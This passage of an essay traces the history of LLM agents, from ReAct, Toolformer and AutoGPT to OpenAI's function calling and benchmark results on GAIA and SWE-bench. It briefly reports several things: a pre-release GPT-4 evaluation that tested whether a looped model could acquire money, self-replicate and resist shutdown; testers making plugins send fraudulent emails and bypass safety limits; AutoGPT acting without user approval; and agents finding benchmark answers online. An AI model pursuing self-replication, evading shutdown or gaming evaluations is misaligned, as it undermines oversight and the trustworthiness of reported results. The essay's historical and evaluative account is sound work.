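3. A filter measures how well the model predicts the following words with and without the call. It keeps the call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. Here L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.
4. The researchers train the model further on the text with the surviving calls included.

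When the finished model writes the start of a tool call, the surrounding program pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

Toolformer started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and on some tests beat a version of GPT-3 about 25 times its size. It scored 40.4% against GPT-3's 14.0% on one set of arithmetic word problems, and 53.5% against 39.8% on one test of completing factual statements. GPT-3 did better on general question answering, with 65.9% against Toolformer's 48.8% on TriviaQA. Schick and colleagues blamed this partly on Toolformer's simple search engine and partly on the fact that it couldn't search again when the first search failed.

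Toolformer learned each call separately, so it couldn't use one tool's output as another's input. This makes it less of an agent than ReAct. The researchers also allowed at most one call per input, to prevent the model from calling tools forever without answering.

In April 2023, Latent Space described Toolformer as less popular than ReAct. This isn't surprising, since a developer can copy a ReAct prompt in minutes but needs data and computing power to retrain a model as Toolformer does. For the same reason, hobbyists could do a lot to speed up the prompting approach, but only organisations that train models could make much use of Toolformer's.

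### Loops already in use

LangChain brought the prompting approach from papers to working developers. Chase released it as an open-source library in October 2022, and within weeks it included ready-made versions of ReAct and a prompt-based MRKL. Developers supplied a list of tools with a sentence describing each, and the library ran the loop of thought, action and observation. Matt Webb was using LangChain when he wrote about the loop in March 2023.

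Others had used language models to control web browsers. Latent Space traces this work to 2021, when Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 operating Chrome to buy a pair of AirPods. About a year later Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, released NatBot, which could make a restaurant reservation through Google's search and maps from a single instruction. These were demonstrations, and nobody published success rates for them, but in both a user typed in a goal and a model worked toward it, well before AutoGPT.

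The closest precedent for AutoGPT came from a safety test of GPT-4. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI risk. According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, the evaluators put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, with a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks in the preliminary tests.

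AutoGPT's design was very similar. It ran code and could start further agents, and according to Latent Space, Richards's original demo was an AI meant to develop and run businesses solely to increase the user's net worth. Richards may have arrived at this design without reading the system card. But OpenAI already knew that people would put GPT-4 in a loop and give it open-ended goals, because it had arranged for someone to try. AutoGPT can't have introduced the company to the idea, although it could still have shown how many people wanted such an agent.

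### March and April 2023

Several research groups released agent designs in the same few weeks. In *ART*, published on 16 March 2023, an unmodified model wrote its reasoning as a program whose steps could call a search engine or run code.

The first version of *Reflexion* (2023) appeared four days later. It built on ReAct and called its system an autonomous agent with dynamic memory and self-reflection. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short criticism of it, which the scaffold stores and includes in the prompt for the next attempt, without changing the model's parameters. The first version reported 97% on ALFWorld, compared with 71% for ReAct, but Reflexion could retry tasks it had failed. On HotpotQA, the paper gave 51% in its abstract and 54% in its results section.

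Other researchers were discussing Reflexion before AutoGPT came out. The robotics researcher Eric Jang heard about the method from a colleague and explained it the next day, 26 March, in his blog post *self reflection* (2023).

*HuggingGPT* appeared as a preprint on 30 March 2023, the day Richards published AutoGPT. It used ChatGPT to control other AI models. ChatGPT split each request into subtasks, picked a model for each subtask from the descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and summarised the results after the models had run. It was meant to work with as little supervision as AutoGPT, and its abstract presented it as a path towards artificial general intelligence.

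CAMEL, from researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, followed on 31 March. In this system, two copies of a model played a user and an assistant and worked through a task by talking to each other. Generative Agents, submitted on 7 April by a team from Stanford and Google, put 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. The program stored a record of each character's experiences and retrieved memories based on how recent, important and relevant they were. The characters planned their days and drew general conclusions from what had happened to them. When the researchers gave one character the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, others spread the invitation and turned up.

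| First public version | System | What it repeats or plans |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | MRKL | A router sends each request to a module |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Thought, action and observation until an answer |
| Late 2022 | LangChain's agents | The same loop, as a library |
| February 2023 | Toolformer | A trained model inserts single tool calls |
| 14 March 2023 | Pre-release GPT-4 test | Running code and delegating to copies |
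| 16 March 2023 | *ART* | Reasoning steps that call tools |
| 20 March 2023 | *Reflexion* | Attempt, criticism, new attempt |
| 30 March 2023 | *HuggingGPT* | A plan of subtasks for other models |
| 30 March 2023 | AutoGPT | Open-ended goals, one command per turn |
| 31 March 2023 | CAMEL | Conversation between two agents |
| 2 April 2023 | BabyAGI | A task list that the model extends and reorders |
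| 7 April 2023 | Generative Agents | Memory, reflection and daily plans |

CAMEL came out a day after AutoGPT, and Generative Agents a week after. Experiments like these take longer than that to design, run and write up, so work on both papers must have started before AutoGPT was public. Papers about agents multiplied after April 2023, but for most of them we can't rule out a later start. Any project begun that month or later could have been inspired by the open agent projects, so it is poor evidence of what would have happened without them.

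Not all the designs in the table are independent, since Reflexion extends ReAct and LangChain copied ReAct. The table includes perhaps four or five separate inventions of the bare loop, but more than ten separate decisions to build an agent. The second count matters more here because it measures how many people were already moving toward agents.

### What AutoGPT added to ReAct

AutoGPT runs essentially the same loop as ReAct. The differences lie mostly around it.

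| | ReAct, answering questions | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One question with a known answer | Up to five goals of any kind, sometimes with no end point |
| Actions | Three | About twenty, including writing files and running code |
| Guidance | Worked examples of similar questions | Rules and a reply format |
| Memory | The prompt | The prompt and a searchable store |
| Self-criticism | None required | Required at every step |
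| Limit on steps | Five or seven | None in continuous mode |
| Intended user | A researcher | Anyone able to install it |

Most of the additions had precedents. Reflexion stored its self-criticisms ten days earlier. The pre-release test of GPT-4 gave the model open-ended goals and let it run code. WebGPT and NatBot used the live web.

The self-made task list is more plausibly new, but it belongs to BabyAGI, since AutoGPT only asked for a fresh plan at each turn. A writer for Latent Space compared BabyAGI with earlier work and found its functions for retrieving context and carrying out tasks mostly familiar. The prioritising function stood out, and because of it he listed planning and prioritisation as a separate capability. He also pointed out that a well-known early study of GPT-4 had named planning, which the newest part of BabyAGI relied on, as one of the model's notable weaknesses.

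AutoGPT's novelty was that it came as a finished program. Researchers had tested agents on benchmark questions, and LangChain provided parts that programmers could assemble. AutoGPT users could enter a goal and watch the program work on it, without knowing how to write prompts or writing any code. That could have had a large effect on how many people tried agents, and a much smaller one on what the best agent could do.

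### From invention to popularity

Several people reached the same idea independently at about the same time that spring, a pattern sociologists call multiple discovery. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal case in science, and that many discoveries appear to have a single author only because rivals give up when they see the result in print. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

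Merton's figures suggest that a typical discovery is far from certain to have a second discoverer. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that such counts roughly fit a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. If each possible discovery has an average of m discoverers, the number of triples divided by the number of doubles should be m ÷ 3. Merton's counts give 51 ÷ 179 = 0.28, so m is about 0.85. If one discoverer were removed, the chance that nobody else would make the discovery is e^−0.85, or 43%. This calculation is rough because it treats all ideas as equally easy to find and Merton's list is not a random sample. But so many people had built an agent loop by early April 2023 that removing Richards and Nakajima would hardly have changed the chance of its being invented.

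Chain-of-thought prompting shows that a technique can be discovered repeatedly without becoming popular. People found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. It didn't spread at the time, apparently because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. The paper that named it came out in January 2022, about a year and a half after those early discoveries.

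The agent loop probably would not have stayed obscure for another year and a half, because the obstacles were smaller by March 2023. Any developer could use the ChatGPT model cheaply, and access to GPT-4 was widening. LangChain's agents did not become a craze in late 2022, but they ran on older or more expensive models, so this is weak evidence that the loop would have stayed obscure. Only 16 days passed between the releases of GPT-4 and AutoGPT, so a different program had very little time to catch on first.

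Research on scientific races gives some support to the idea that a runner-up could have taken AutoGPT's place. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams of structural biologists working independently on the same protein structure. The team that published second received less attention than the winner, but still a substantial share. This finding may apply less to AutoGPT, because biologists have to keep up with new structures in their field, while nobody has to look at a new program on GitHub.

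AutoGPT and BabyAGI sped up public awareness of agents by however long it would have taken another agent program to go viral without them. Suppose that people release n agent programs a month and that each has a probability p of going viral. The average wait for the next hit is then 1 ÷ (n × p) months. To use invented numbers, with four releases a month the wait is two months if each has a one-in-eight chance, and ten months if each has a one-in-forty chance. The record of spring 2023 shows that n was high, but there is much less evidence about p.

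The limited evidence on p is mixed. Webb's article, Reflexion and the pre-release test caused far less excitement than AutoGPT, although GPT-4 was already out or about to be. But none of them offered the public a program that people could run with their own goals. AutoGPT and BabyAGI both did, and both became hugely popular within two weeks. BabyAGI may have owed some of its success to AutoGPT, in which case it would not be fully independent evidence. Even so, a wait of some weeks or a few months looks more likely than a wait of a year.

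## Whether OpenAI's plugins and function calling owed anything to the open projects

If the open agent projects changed any decision at a large laboratory, it was most likely OpenAI's decision to release function calling. Function calling came out 75 days after AutoGPT's code and made agents much easier to build. But OpenAI had trained a model to use a web browser in 2021, and it had announced both plugins and a plan to offer them to outside developers a week before Richards put anything on GitHub. Developers had also been asking for a more reliable way to connect models to their own software, often for purposes unrelated to autonomous agents. Their demand probably shaped function calling, but there is no good evidence that AutoGPT did.

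### WebGPT and plugins

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. According to *Function Calling is All You Need* (Bigio, 2025), the written version of a workshop Bigio gave as an OpenAI engineer, the model wrote browser commands from a fixed set, which a scaffold carried out. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people searching for answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, then used human preferences between answers to favour the better ones. The model could act, observe the result and act again, but only with the browser commands it had practised.

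Plugins removed that restriction. A developer put a service online, used a standard format called OpenAPI to describe the requests it accepted, and added a short file explaining what the service was for. When a user switched the plugin on, OpenAI added this documentation to ChatGPT's prompt, and the model decided when to call the service. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of 23 March, listed plugins from twelve outside organisations, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, and two of OpenAI's own, a web browser and a code interpreter.

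AutoGPT can't have caused any of this. Richards may have shown early demos before he published his code, but OpenAI's preparations must have taken much longer than a few days. Twelve outside organisations had already built plugins. OpenAI had run user studies of the code interpreter, and its testers had found ways to make unprotected plugins send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. The company responded with tight limits. Its browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access. AutoGPT's continuous mode, by contrast, ran code and browsed the web without the user's approval.

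The dates don't rule out that open source in general influenced OpenAI. OpenAI credited its browsing work to WebGPT and similar systems from other laboratories, but it also wrote that users had wanted plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. It didn't name any project in that sentence, but LangChain's agents had been public for about five months, so OpenAI could easily have had them in mind.

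### How a function call works

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT, but function calling gave developers the same ability in their own programs. OpenAI explained in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had fine-tuned (trained further) new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a function would help and to return a request in the right format.

Suppose a bicycle shop wants an assistant that can answer questions about prices. Its developer writes an ordinary function, `get_price`, that looks up a bike in the shop's database. She then sends the model a customer's question about the price of a Hauler 2 in euros, together with this description, called a schema:

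```json
{
  "name": "get_price",
  "description": "Look up the current price of a bike",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "bike": {"type": "string"},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD"]}
    },
    "required": ["bike", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The bike and its price are invented, but the steps are the real ones:

1. **The model replies with a request.** Slightly simplified, it is `{"name": "get_price", "arguments": {"bike": "Hauler 2", "currency": "EUR"}}`.
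2. **The developer's program runs the function.** OpenAI's model only asks for the call, so the program can check the arguments first, or refuse.
3. **The program returns the result.** It adds `{"price": 4990, "currency": "EUR"}` to the conversation, labelled as the function's output, and sends everything back to the model.
4. **The model uses the result.** It tells the customer that the bike costs €4,990, or requests another function if it needs more information.

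OpenAI inserts the schema into the model's standing instructions in a syntax that the model learned during training, so every function takes up part of the context window and adds to the bill. The `enum` line restricts the currency to two choices. Bigio recommended such restrictions because they leave the model fewer ways to contradict itself. For example, if a switch has separate true-or-false settings for "on" and "off", the model can request both at once. A single setting with two allowed values prevents this.

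An agent repeats these steps until the model stops requesting functions. Bigio wrote this loop in about twenty lines of Python. It is essentially AutoGPT's loop without the list of goals, the required self-criticism or the searchable store of notes.

AutoGPT relied on its prompt to get GPT-4 to use the right format, whereas OpenAI trained the model to use the format for function calling. Stricter methods existed, as the prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out in Latent Space's *Emergency Pod* (2023), a discussion held on the day of the release. A program can restrict a model, at every token, to continuations that fit a formal grammar, as another developer was doing with Meta's Llama. OpenAI relied on fine-tuning alone and warned that the model might still produce faulty syntax or make things up. Function calling therefore reduced one of AutoGPT's problems, badly formatted commands, but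 a correctly formatted request could still repeat the previous search or pursue the wrong goal.

### The case for an internal origin

In Latent Space's paraphrase, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described function calling as the mechanism underlying plugins. If that is right, OpenAI already had much of what it needed in March. Outsiders couldn't check this. *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* (Rickard, 2023) noted three weeks before the release that OpenAI hadn't published how plugins worked internally, and that plugins might have used something like Toolformer or a custom design.

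The announcements support Brockman's account. Two of the three people who wrote the function-calling announcement, Atty Eleti and Logan Kilpatrick, also contributed to plugins. The first use OpenAI suggested for function calling was building chatbots that call outside tools, as ChatGPT did with plugins. OpenAI also referred to safety lessons from the plugins trial.

More importantly, OpenAI wrote on 23 March, before AutoGPT was public, that it would extend plugins beyond ChatGPT to API users after a trial period and let developers integrate them into their own applications. Function calling wasn't quite what OpenAI had promised, because developers had to supply their own functions and couldn't switch on an existing plugin such as Expedia's. But it served the same purpose, so AutoGPT could at most have affected when OpenAI kept its promise and in what form.

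OpenAI also had its own reason to move from plugins to function calling. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that plugins didn't yet have product-market fit, meaning that there wasn't clear demand for them as a product. Willison reported the remark in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* shortly before function calling was released, citing a blog post that its publisher had since withdrawn. Willison used the browser and code interpreter daily but hadn't kept using any plugins from other companies. If people didn't want to reach other companies' services through ChatGPT, it made sense to let those companies put the model into their own products. OpenAI retired plugins in spring 2024, according to MIT Sloan, but kept function calling.

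The timing could also reflect a routine update. OpenAI dated the GPT-4 version with function calling 13 June, almost exactly three months after the original of 14 March. Two dates are too few to establish a schedule, but they fit a regular release at least as well as a hurried response to AutoGPT.

If AutoGPT's popularity persuaded OpenAI to include function calling in June, and OpenAI would otherwise have waited for its next large set of developer updates on 6 November, then it brought the release forward by 146 days. If the popularity only made a team finish somewhat faster, the gain might be two or three weeks. No known fact about OpenAI's work that spring supports either figure, and the promise made in March is a reason to favour a number near zero.

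### Developers' demand, and AutoGPT's share of it

Several speakers in the June discussion, including Goodside, thought OpenAI added function calling in response to developers. Shawn Wang, Latent Space's co-host, said that OpenAI had "taken an existing user pattern and baked it into the api". He considered the release incremental, since developers had long used prompts to make models return JSON or choose from a list. Willison thought that most people who asked for reliable JSON wanted the model to choose which function their program should run. He had tried to build this himself and found it hard to get the model to choose the right function at the right time. None of the speakers worked at OpenAI, so they were guessing at its motives, but they knew the demand first-hand.

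That demand was older than AutoGPT. As Willison wrote in *OpenAI* (2023) on the day of the release, function calling was effectively the ReAct pattern with models fine-tuned to carry it out. ReAct and LangChain's version of it both dated from late 2022.

Demand for function calling also extended beyond autonomous agents. OpenAI advertised uses such as turning a question about how many orders a customer placed last month into a database query and extracting people's names and birthdays from a Wikipedia article, neither of which requires an agent. Wang expected the release to change the plans of LangChain, Guardrails (a library for checking what models produce) and a chatbot that answers questions about PDF files. Their developers would have wanted function calling even if nobody had written AutoGPT.

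AutoGPT's users had an unusually strong need for correctly formatted replies. A chatbot that makes one function call can try again if the format is wrong, but an agent has to get through dozens of calls. Suppose each reply has an independent 98% chance of being valid. A 50-step run then has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no invalid reply, and raising the chance per reply to 99.5% brings that to 78%. These percentages are invented, and a good scaffold can repeat a failed call, but compounding errors could have made an old complaint more urgent once many people were suddenly building agents. AutoGPT could plausibly have influenced OpenAI in this way, though there is no record that it did.

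The design of function calling gives little sign of AutoGPT either.

| | AutoGPT | ChatGPT plugins | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tools | AutoGPT's developers | The user, up to three plugins at a time | The application's developer |
| How the model sees them | A numbered list of commands | Documentation in the prompt | Schemas in the prompt |
| How it learns the request format | Instructions in the prompt | Not public in spring 2023 | Fine-tuning |
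| Who writes the loop | AutoGPT's developers | OpenAI | The application's developer |
| User's goals kept as a list | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory self-criticism | Yes | No | No |

Function calling has none of the features that set AutoGPT apart. Both use structured requests that name a tool and its inputs, but LangChain already offered these, and OpenAI had its own version in plugins.

Wang even thought that OpenAI and agent builders were moving towards different designs. With function calling, the model calls a function, receives the result and decides what to do next. By June, he said, agent builders were moving towards programs that ordinary code controlled, calling a model only for particular jobs. His example was Voyager, an agent that used a model to draft code and then reused whatever code worked, which was faster and cheaper than asking the model again. AutoGPT itself left the model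 in control, so it may still have influenced OpenAI, but Wang's account suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply copying what agent builders wanted.

LangChain is a better candidate, because developers used it for ordinary applications as well as agents. Without LangChain and similar libraries, OpenAI might have had fewer requests for such a feature and fewer examples to learn from. Most of that demand would have remained even if AutoGPT and BabyAGI had never become popular.

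### What people at the laboratories have said

Bigio's 2025 workshop offers the fullest history of function calling from someone at OpenAI. He traced it from models that only continued a text, through models trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, to WebGPT, Toolformer and the launch of function calling in June 2023. He included work from outside OpenAI, crediting Toolformer to Meta, but mentioned neither AutoGPT nor LangChain. Their absence is slight evidence against their having influenced OpenAI. But Bigio was teaching developers a technique, and such a history can easily leave out the customers and competitors who made the company want it.

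Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI at the time, came closer to crediting outsiders. In a hackathon speech that June, summarised by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief (2023), he discussed why entrepreneurs, not the big laboratories, were at the forefront of agents. He also warned that agents that worked in the long term could take ten years to build. If an OpenAI researcher thought outsiders led the field, his colleagues may well have been learning from them. But he was encouraging an audience of builders, and the newsletter doesn't connect his remark to function calling or any other decision.

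Karpathy also told the audience that OpenAI had been interested in agents long before 2023. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*, an automated summary of the speech, reports that he worked there in 2016 on World of Bits, a project to build an agent that could use a keyboard and mouse to order flights or food on simple web pages.

The record lacks an account from Eleti, Kilpatrick or their co-author Jeff Harris of when work on function calling began, who asked for it, and whether the excitement of April changed the schedule. Their announcement mentions neither AutoGPT nor LangChain. Brockman explained where the mechanism came from, Altman commented on demand for plugins, and Bigio described a technical lineage, but none of these remarks explains why OpenAI released function calling when it did.

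All this testimony concerns OpenAI, so it doesn't establish the motives of Google or Anthropic. In the June discussion, one speaker believed that Vertex, Google's platform for developers, had recently added a way to specify the structure of a model's JSON output, though he hadn't tried it. Another hadn't seen anything similar for Claude, Anthropic's model. If the first speaker was right, OpenAI and Google offered related features at nearly the same time. That would be consistent with a common demand from developers, but it is weak evidence on whether AutoGPT had added to that demand.

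### The Assistants API and Operator

AutoGPT came early enough that it could have influenced OpenAI's later products, but other causes also had more time to act. In November 2023, OpenAI released the Assistants API, which stored conversations on its servers, ran code, searched uploaded files and could request a developer's own functions. This was much closer to AutoGPT than function calling alone, because OpenAI now provided memory and tools that developers had had to assemble themselves. It was also an obvious next step from function calling, since everyone who used that feature had to write similar code to store the history and return results. The resemblance to AutoGPT therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI took the idea from it or built a service that its existing customers needed anyway.

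In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user. It worked from screenshots, clicking and typing, and could fill in forms and place orders. Its model combined the vision capabilities of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people scored 72.4%.

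Operator resembles World of Bits far more than it resembles AutoGPT, which could use only the commands its developers had written in advance. AutoGPT's popularity could still have persuaded OpenAI to put more money or people into agents. Evidence for that would have to come from budgets, hiring or staff recollections, none of which OpenAI published with its tools.

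## Whether the model or the scaffold held agents back

The people AutoGPT drew into writing scaffolds in 2023 could have advanced agents much only if GPT-4 was good enough to act as an agent and bad scaffolds were holding it back. Later test results give some evidence that both the model and the scaffolds were limits. Better scaffolds multiplied the scores of GPT-4-class models within about a year, but AutoGPT was not one of the better scaffolds. By 2025, new models did so well in very plain loops that much of the earlier scaffold work no longer made a difference.

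An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. The gain from improving either one is the difference in score when only that part changes. Developers who announce a new agent have often changed both, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### AutoGPT on GAIA

The nearest thing to a controlled test of AutoGPT was *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions for AI assistants published in November 2023. The questions are easy for people but tedious. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A harder one involves identifying an astronaut in a NASA photograph, finding his training group, and working out which member of it spent the least time in space. Every question has one short answer, so a program can mark the responses.

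Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for all 466 questions are averages weighted by the number of questions in each level.

| System | Level 1 (146) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
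|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 6.8 |

AutoGPT got about 22 questions right, compared with about 20 for GPT-4 on its own. It did better than GPT-4 on Level 1 but worse on Level 2, where it answered one of 245 questions correctly. It took 40 times as long as GPT-4 on Level 1, and slightly longer than the people, who got nearly everything right.

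*MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results for the 300 questions whose answers the GAIA team kept private. AutoGPT scored 5.0% (15 correct answers) and GPT-4 scored 4.0% (12 correct answers). The table also gives 14.6% for GPT-4 with plugins, but that figure repeats the result for the full set.

The AutoGPT scaffold therefore added almost nothing to GPT-4 on this test. Bias against AutoGPT probably doesn't explain the result, because one of the paper's six authors, Craig Swift, worked for AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the program's prompts or model settings caused the poor result and said it needed a new evaluation.

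Plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score, but a researcher had to guess which abilities each question would need, then switch on either ChatGPT's code-execution mode or up to three outside plugins. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues called the plugin score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do if it could automatically select from stable plugins. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the score exactly, because plugins kept changing or disappearing from OpenAI's store.

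Even so, the plugin runs show that GPT-4 could do more than it did in AutoGPT. Asked where a researcher's Vietnamese specimens had ended up, GPT-4 without plugins replied that it couldn't browse the internet. With a browser, it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in one search. Asked about the colours of an object in the film *Goldfinger*, it searched once, changed the query to mention a parachute, and got the answer right. AutoGPT could search the web too, so a lack of access doesn't explain its poor results.

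Later scaffolds did much better with similar models. Song and colleagues report GAIA scores of 24.3% for FRIDAY, an agent that used GPT-4, and 25.9% for their own MMAC-Copilot, which ran mainly on GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo scored 6.7% without a scaffold. MMAC-Copilot divides the work among several prompted roles, including a planner, a programmer and a viewer that reads screenshots. A "mentor" checks the screen after each subtask and sends the plan back for revision if something went wrong. Part of the gain came from adding vision, since some GAIA questions come with images or other files that a text-only model can't open.

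This is the best evidence that scaffold work in 2023 and 2024 advanced what agents could do. Song and colleagues call AutoGPT a milestone for breaking complex tasks into smaller ones, so the open agent projects may deserve a little of the credit. But they place their own team of specialised roles in a line of multi-agent research that includes CAMEL, whose developers started work before AutoGPT was public.

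### GAIA in 2025

The Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard makes it easier to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran many models through shared scaffolds and recorded accuracy and cost. The project's *GAIA Benchmark* page covers 165 questions from the public part of the test and lists several models in two different scaffolds.

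| Model | Score in the better scaffold (%) | Score in the worse scaffold (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2 | 35.8 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2 | 47.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7 | 19.4 | 13.3 |

Results from the two Claude models show that scaffolds still mattered in 2025, although GPT-4.1's results alone would suggest otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in another.

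Even so, the lowest score on the GAIA leaderboard, 19.4% for a cheap Google model in its worse scaffold, is higher than GPT-4's score with plugins that people had picked for each question. The two tests used different sets of questions, and the 2025 scaffolds probably had better browsers and file readers than AutoGPT. We don't have a run of GPT-4.1 in the AutoGPT of 2023, or of the original GPT-4 in a 2025 scaffold, so we can't say how much of the rise from about 5% to about 50% came from the model.

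Some of the 2025 scores may also be too high, because the answers to these 165 questions are public and agents that can search the web could find them. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents finding the official answers online in eight cases on another test, AssistantBench, but didn't report the same for GAIA.

These results suggest that A, the acceleration, varies with the level of performance. Scaffold builders got GPT-4-class models to about 25% on GAIA in 2024, perhaps months before a model in a plain loop would have reached that level. They probably did much less to help agents pass 60% sooner, because the agents that passed it ran on models released in 2025.

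### Fixing software with the model held constant

SWE-bench separates the two gains more clearly. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from GitHub. The agent gets the project's code and has to write a change that passes the tests. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of them, and SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of 500 that people have checked.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, compared three scaffolds with the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. These are the results on SWE-bench Lite.

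| Scaffold | Tasks solved (%) | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: a search program picks relevant files and the model writes the change in one go | 2.7 | $0.13 |
| Shell only: the model runs ordinary Linux commands in a loop and sees the results | 11.0 | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent: the same kind of loop, with commands made for language models | 18.0 | $1.67 |

The loop alone quadrupled the score, and better commands added another seven percentage points. Claude 3 Opus, tested in two of the scaffolds, scored 4.3% with retrieval and 13.0% with SWE-agent. So scaffolds were already making a difference before 2025.

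Yang and colleagues' main idea was that a language model needs different software from a person. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time. A search returns a short summary, or a request for a narrower query if there are more than 50 matches. A syntax checker runs on each edit, and the scaffold rejects invalid edits with an explanation. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five observations to one line each, which keeps old file contents from filling the context window.

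The researchers then changed these features one at a time. The score fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the edit command, to 12.7% when the agent was shown whole files, and to 15.0% when it kept the full history. Most surprisingly, the agent solved fewer tasks with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many editors do for people (12.0%), than with no special search tool (15.7%). It tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context window, much as AutoGPT users had seen their agents keep researching without finishing.

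A good scaffold helped only once the model met some minimum standard. Enthusiasts could have written the code for SWE-agent in April 2023, but the standard GPT-4 of the time would have struggled to run it. Its context window was 8,000 tokens, the same size as Llama 3's, which Yang and colleagues thought was too small for their agent. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, could take 128,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues also tried DeepSeek Coder, which performed poorly as an agent.

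SWE-agent built on academic research. Its loop came from ReAct, whose lead author, Shunyu Yao, also co-wrote SWE-agent. The shell-only version came from InterCode, an earlier research framework. Progress was also possible that year without an agent loop. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a system called Agentless got competitive results from a fixed sequence in which the model located the fault, wrote a repair and checked it.

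### Holding the scaffold constant

In 2025, the SWE-agent developers returned to a design close to their shell-only version. Their mini-SWE-agent gives the model a Linux shell as its only tool, and its main agent class has fewer than 100 lines of code, according to SWE-bench (2025). The project's page on PyPI, which distributes Python software, says that each command runs independently, with no shell session kept open between commands. The SWE-bench site describes the setup as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

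A scaffold this small is useful for comparing models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has results for dozens of them in mini-SWE-agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54.4% of the 500 tasks, GPT-5 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 76.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 88.6% and Claude Opus 5 97.0%. Changing the model raised the score by about 43 points while the scaffold stayed a short script. The official leaderboard, which Willison charted in February 2026, gives a similar score for Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8%.

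The 43 points aren't directly comparable with the 15 points that separate retrieval from SWE-agent, because the tasks are different. Newer models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, because the original repairs are public on GitHub. But memorisation would explain why a plain shell is now enough only if the models had memorised most of the benchmark.

Vals AI also ran two of the models in commercial coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, slightly below its 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in Factory, compared with 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The commercial agents were cheaper and mostly faster. Claude Code took about two and a quarter minutes and cost 67 cents per task, while mini-SWE-agent took nine and a half minutes and cost $1.92. On these tasks, the more elaborate scaffolds seem to have saved time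 and money without solving more problems.

A better scaffold can still improve results. SWE-bench's developers had mini-SWE-agent switch at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from one turn to the next, and it scored higher than with either model alone. This would have been easy to try in 2023, but it requires at least two models that can each do the job.

### How planning and error recovery moved into the model

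Laboratories made models better at working in loops partly by training them in loops. A model that has only learned to predict text has mostly read finished work, with the false starts removed. It has seen little of what to do when its own last command has just failed. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks gives it that practice. For programming, a simplified version goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times inside a scaffold, reading files, running commands and editing code.
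2. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward R, say 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
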